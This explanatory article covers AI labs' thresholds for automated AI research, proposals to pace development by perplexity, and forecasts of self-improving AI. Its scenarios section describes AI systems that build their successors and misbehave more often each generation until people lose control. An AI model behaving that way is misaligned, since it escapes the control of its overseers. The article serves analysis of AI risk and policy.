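Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra explains, the threshold has two conditions in the version in force since July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Second, AI must be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

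Crossing this threshold would be a warning that the strong form may be near, but the threshold can't be used as a test for it. A laboratory could cross it with people still making every important decision, and a system that did all the research alone, but slowly, would not cross it.

In August 2026, Anthropic said the factor was still below two, but SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of its risk report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. One indicator was at 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

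The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR's later estimate of the pace ranged from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can be certain that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, let alone on which day.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's view that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration would satisfy the second condition fairly easily, since that condition only requires AI to be a plausible cause.

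The first condition is more doubtful because the baselines differ. METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained before AI helped much. If that fastest pace was 20% above METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's. However, the condition only requires Anthropic to expect a doubling, so if it does, it should not wait for the data to confirm it.

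### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or improvements the size of a model generation arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

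OpenAI's Critical level is much closer to the strong form than Anthropic's threshold is. Its speed criterion is a fivefold acceleration instead of a doubling, but people could still be setting the aims in a laboratory moving at that speed. The criterion about research scientists is a better sign of autonomy, though OpenAI would need a way to test for it, and tests of research judgement are still few and small.

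OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below High in July. By September the company had its automated "research intern". Whether an intern for every researcher is worth as much as a mid-career engineer is a matter of judgement. The definitions may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### What happens when a company crosses a threshold

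Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically stop anything. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the most important provisions are the regular risk reports, a roadmap of future safety work, and the points at which senior leaders, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the board) can veto a big advance. Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can also redefine its thresholds, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research.

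Outsiders can at least check the risk reports. METR reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information in the August report when it could have withheld it.

One such disclosure concerned an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly. Withholding a model from customers matters less for recursive self-improvement than for other dangers, because the company can still use the model internally to help build its successor.

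OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter as written. A High rating for self-improvement requires tighter security. If the rating is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

The nearest precedent for a Critical rating in self-improvement is in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in that area. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released the model that month. Constantin reported that the new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. If OpenAI treated self-improvement the same way, a Critical rating would bring extra safeguards and some delay, but probably not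 a long halt.

### Pacing development by perplexity

A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, therefore proposed on November 30 that laboratories adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. The first check would measure how well people can monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and what would count as passing.

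OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what a model can do comes from its ability to predict text, and that the later stages of training mainly harness this ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7), and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

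Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it would reflect improvements in methods. A laboratory whose AI systems kept finding better methods could build much stronger models while staying under a compute limit, but the models' perplexity would fall. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan values loss as a research tool and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

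GPT-4o and o3 illustrated the point about missing capabilities, and Kaplan's figures show a similar gap for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. If doubling training compute adds 4.5 points, as it does on Epoch's version of the index, that difference is equivalent to about an elevenfold increase in compute. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit would therefore have given almost no warning of the rise of reasoning models.

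Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used reasoning models with openly available weights to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the frontier normally gained 15 points a year, a laboratory that could not lower the perplexity of its base models would still gain about 8. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace, but is unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories. They might put far more work into post-training if that were the only way forward, in which case the limit would slow them even less.

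The scores also can't be compared between companies, because each laboratory measures loss on its own private code. A shared limit would require a common test text that is kept out of every laboratory's training data. Without one, each company would need its own limit. Outsiders would have to check the result, and The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, though Kaplan's reply discusses independent evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

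Anthropic had already written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. OpenAI's proposal offers a possible trigger and partly addresses what would lift the pause, but leaves open who decides. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It considers verification harder than in past arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment that has many other purposes.

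### What would laboratories have to publish?

A more direct sign of the strong form is the share of the work that AI does without people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) defines "leading" as being able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

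Even at 100%, this share would not establish the strong form, because a person could still be writing every prompt and checking every result. A laboratory could test for the strong form directly by letting a system plan, train and evaluate a complete successor while people watched but did not help. It would then compare the successor with what its own staff would have built. Nobody has reported such a test for a frontier model. The test would be expensive, and a laboratory might reasonably consider it too dangerous to run at full scale.

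Whether the acceleration sustains itself is a separate question, and Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for data that would help answer it. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends mainly on four quantities.

| Quantity | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Shows how fast methods improve, apart from extra chips | Outside estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year |
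| Growth of staff and experiment compute | Shows how much effort those improvements took | Partial estimates, few after 2024 |
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers | Indicates how much AI contributes | No laboratory's share |
| Extra research done with each better model | Shows whether the loop is strong enough | Staff polls and rough inferences from code |

Laboratories probably have most of these figures already. Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment because they could help competitors. For the same reason, a company is unlikely to publish such figures unless others do too. Laboratories could perhaps agree to release growth rates, which would reveal less than the methods, or they could show the details only to evaluators.

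### When do forecasters expect it?

People who seem to disagree about timing are often forecasting different events. In November 2026, Cotra extrapolated the acceleration at Anthropic, and Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the company's data on automation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had made a forecast in May, which X-Risk Daily reported in *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and two weeks later the researcher Ege Erdil gave slower forecasts in a debate that Patel published.

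| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Todd | Claude leads research at Anthropic | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | Nearly full automation of that research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Clark | AI capable of fully autonomous AI research and development | More than 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
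| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Clark's forecast is the closest to the strong form. Erdil's 20% is for the same date but requires more to happen, so the two forecasts don't necessarily conflict. If Clark's 60% is right, and a third of those cases lead to AI better than any expert before 2029, the result is Erdil's 20%. They could agree on when the strong form will arrive and still differ on how fast AI would improve afterwards.

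Cotra calls the one-year figure a naive extrapolation. A simplified calculation shows how a doubled pace could lead to it. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would previously have made in two. Suppose that each further block of progress of that size doubles the pace again. The next block takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many would fit into the next year. But if each block raises the pace by only 10%, the next one takes eleven months and the next ten take about six years. It is not yet possible to tell which case applies, because METR found only one change of pace. Cotra considers the METR assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. The one-year figure is best read as a reason to look for a second change of pace.

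Todd's forecast appears to rest on measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. If "leading research" means leading more than half of it, the share has to rise from 26% in September 2026 to 50% by mid-2027. Shares of this kind usually follow an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it nears 100%. A standard curve through those two points reaches only about two thirds by the end of 2027, so the share would have to rise more steeply for the research to be almost fully automated by then. The last tasks may also be the hardest to hand over, since they include deciding what to study.

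X-Risk Daily gives only Clark's conclusion, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, describes a trend that makes the date easier to understand. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. Claude Opus 3 managed four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours a year after that. At the current rate, doubling every four months, the length would reach about 460 hours, or eleven working weeks, by the end of 2027 and nearly two working years by the end of 2028. A system that could do two years of research on its own might well do much of the work of building its successor. But about half of its attempts at tasks that long would fail, and METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research.

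Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed his view largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Pachocki also compares AI research with mathematics, and thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. The comparison is strongest for problems such as finding a training method that lowers the loss, because a laboratory can check the answer, as in mathematics. It is weaker for choosing which problems matter, and it is also limited because mathematicians can test an idea without a large stock of chips.

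Erdil has long argued that computing power and data limit how far AI can speed up its own development. This is why Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, even though Erdil sees a real chance of an early explosion. If research needs far more experiments than the available chips allow, the explosion would stall, and automation would depend on slower growth in chips, data and investment.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ABC News reports, though this is a goal rather than a forecast. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* says the company also wants to find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. If OpenAI succeeds at both, it could have a system capable of the strong form and still choose to work in the weak form.

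### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic describes three possible futures without giving dates or probabilities. In one, progress stalls because models never learn good research judgement or because chips and energy run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. This trend is only moderate evidence, since good judgement is one of the hardest abilities to measure and a stall in it might not show up in the charts for some time.

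Even if AI progress stalled, today's models would still have large effects on the world. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Claude Mythos Preview to secure other organisations' software, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws. The bottleneck in cyber-defence is now fixing flaws fast enough rather than finding them.

Anthropic considers the most powerful version of the weak form, in which efficiency gains compound, the most likely scenario. It could continue for years or be a short stage before the last scenario, depending on whether models learn to choose research problems well.

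The last scenario is the strong form. Anthropic is least certain about whether such systems would keep doing what people intend. The systems might solve that problem themselves, or be wise enough to stop. But the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lost control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to find out which was happening.

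Even then, life outside the laboratory would change more slowly. However intelligent AI became, it would still take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and elections would still happen on their scheduled dates. Anthropic expects robotics to follow quickly, which would remove some physical limits but not these delays.

### How have earlier forecasts done?

Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's team did not expect a large acceleration either. That forecast is far below METR's estimate of 2, but the two may not be directly comparable, because Greenblatt may have meant only the speed-up that AI causes. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, Anthropic moves about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. If AI's share is nearer to Tadepalli's 44%, the factor is only about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's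 range. The forecast was probably too cautious, but how far it missed depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused, which is disputed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has been more accurate than many people expected. In it, AI speeds up progress in methods to 1.5 times the normal rate by early 2026, three times by January 2027 and four times by March 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. Mowshowitz puts the real acceleration several months ahead of this schedule. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic would then have reached the scenario's January 2027 level by October 2026. At the low end of METR's range, however, methods would be improving only about 1.6 times as fast, which would be behind the scenario's schedule. The scenario's most dramatic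 predictions are for 2027 and have not yet been tested.

According to METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, AI might match people in under a decade at research projects that take several months. At the current rate of doubling, models would complete half of such projects by about the end of 2027. OpenAI says it met its September 2026 goal for a research intern on time. Its March 2028 goal requires a larger step, from carrying out tasks that people define to deciding which tasks are worth doing.
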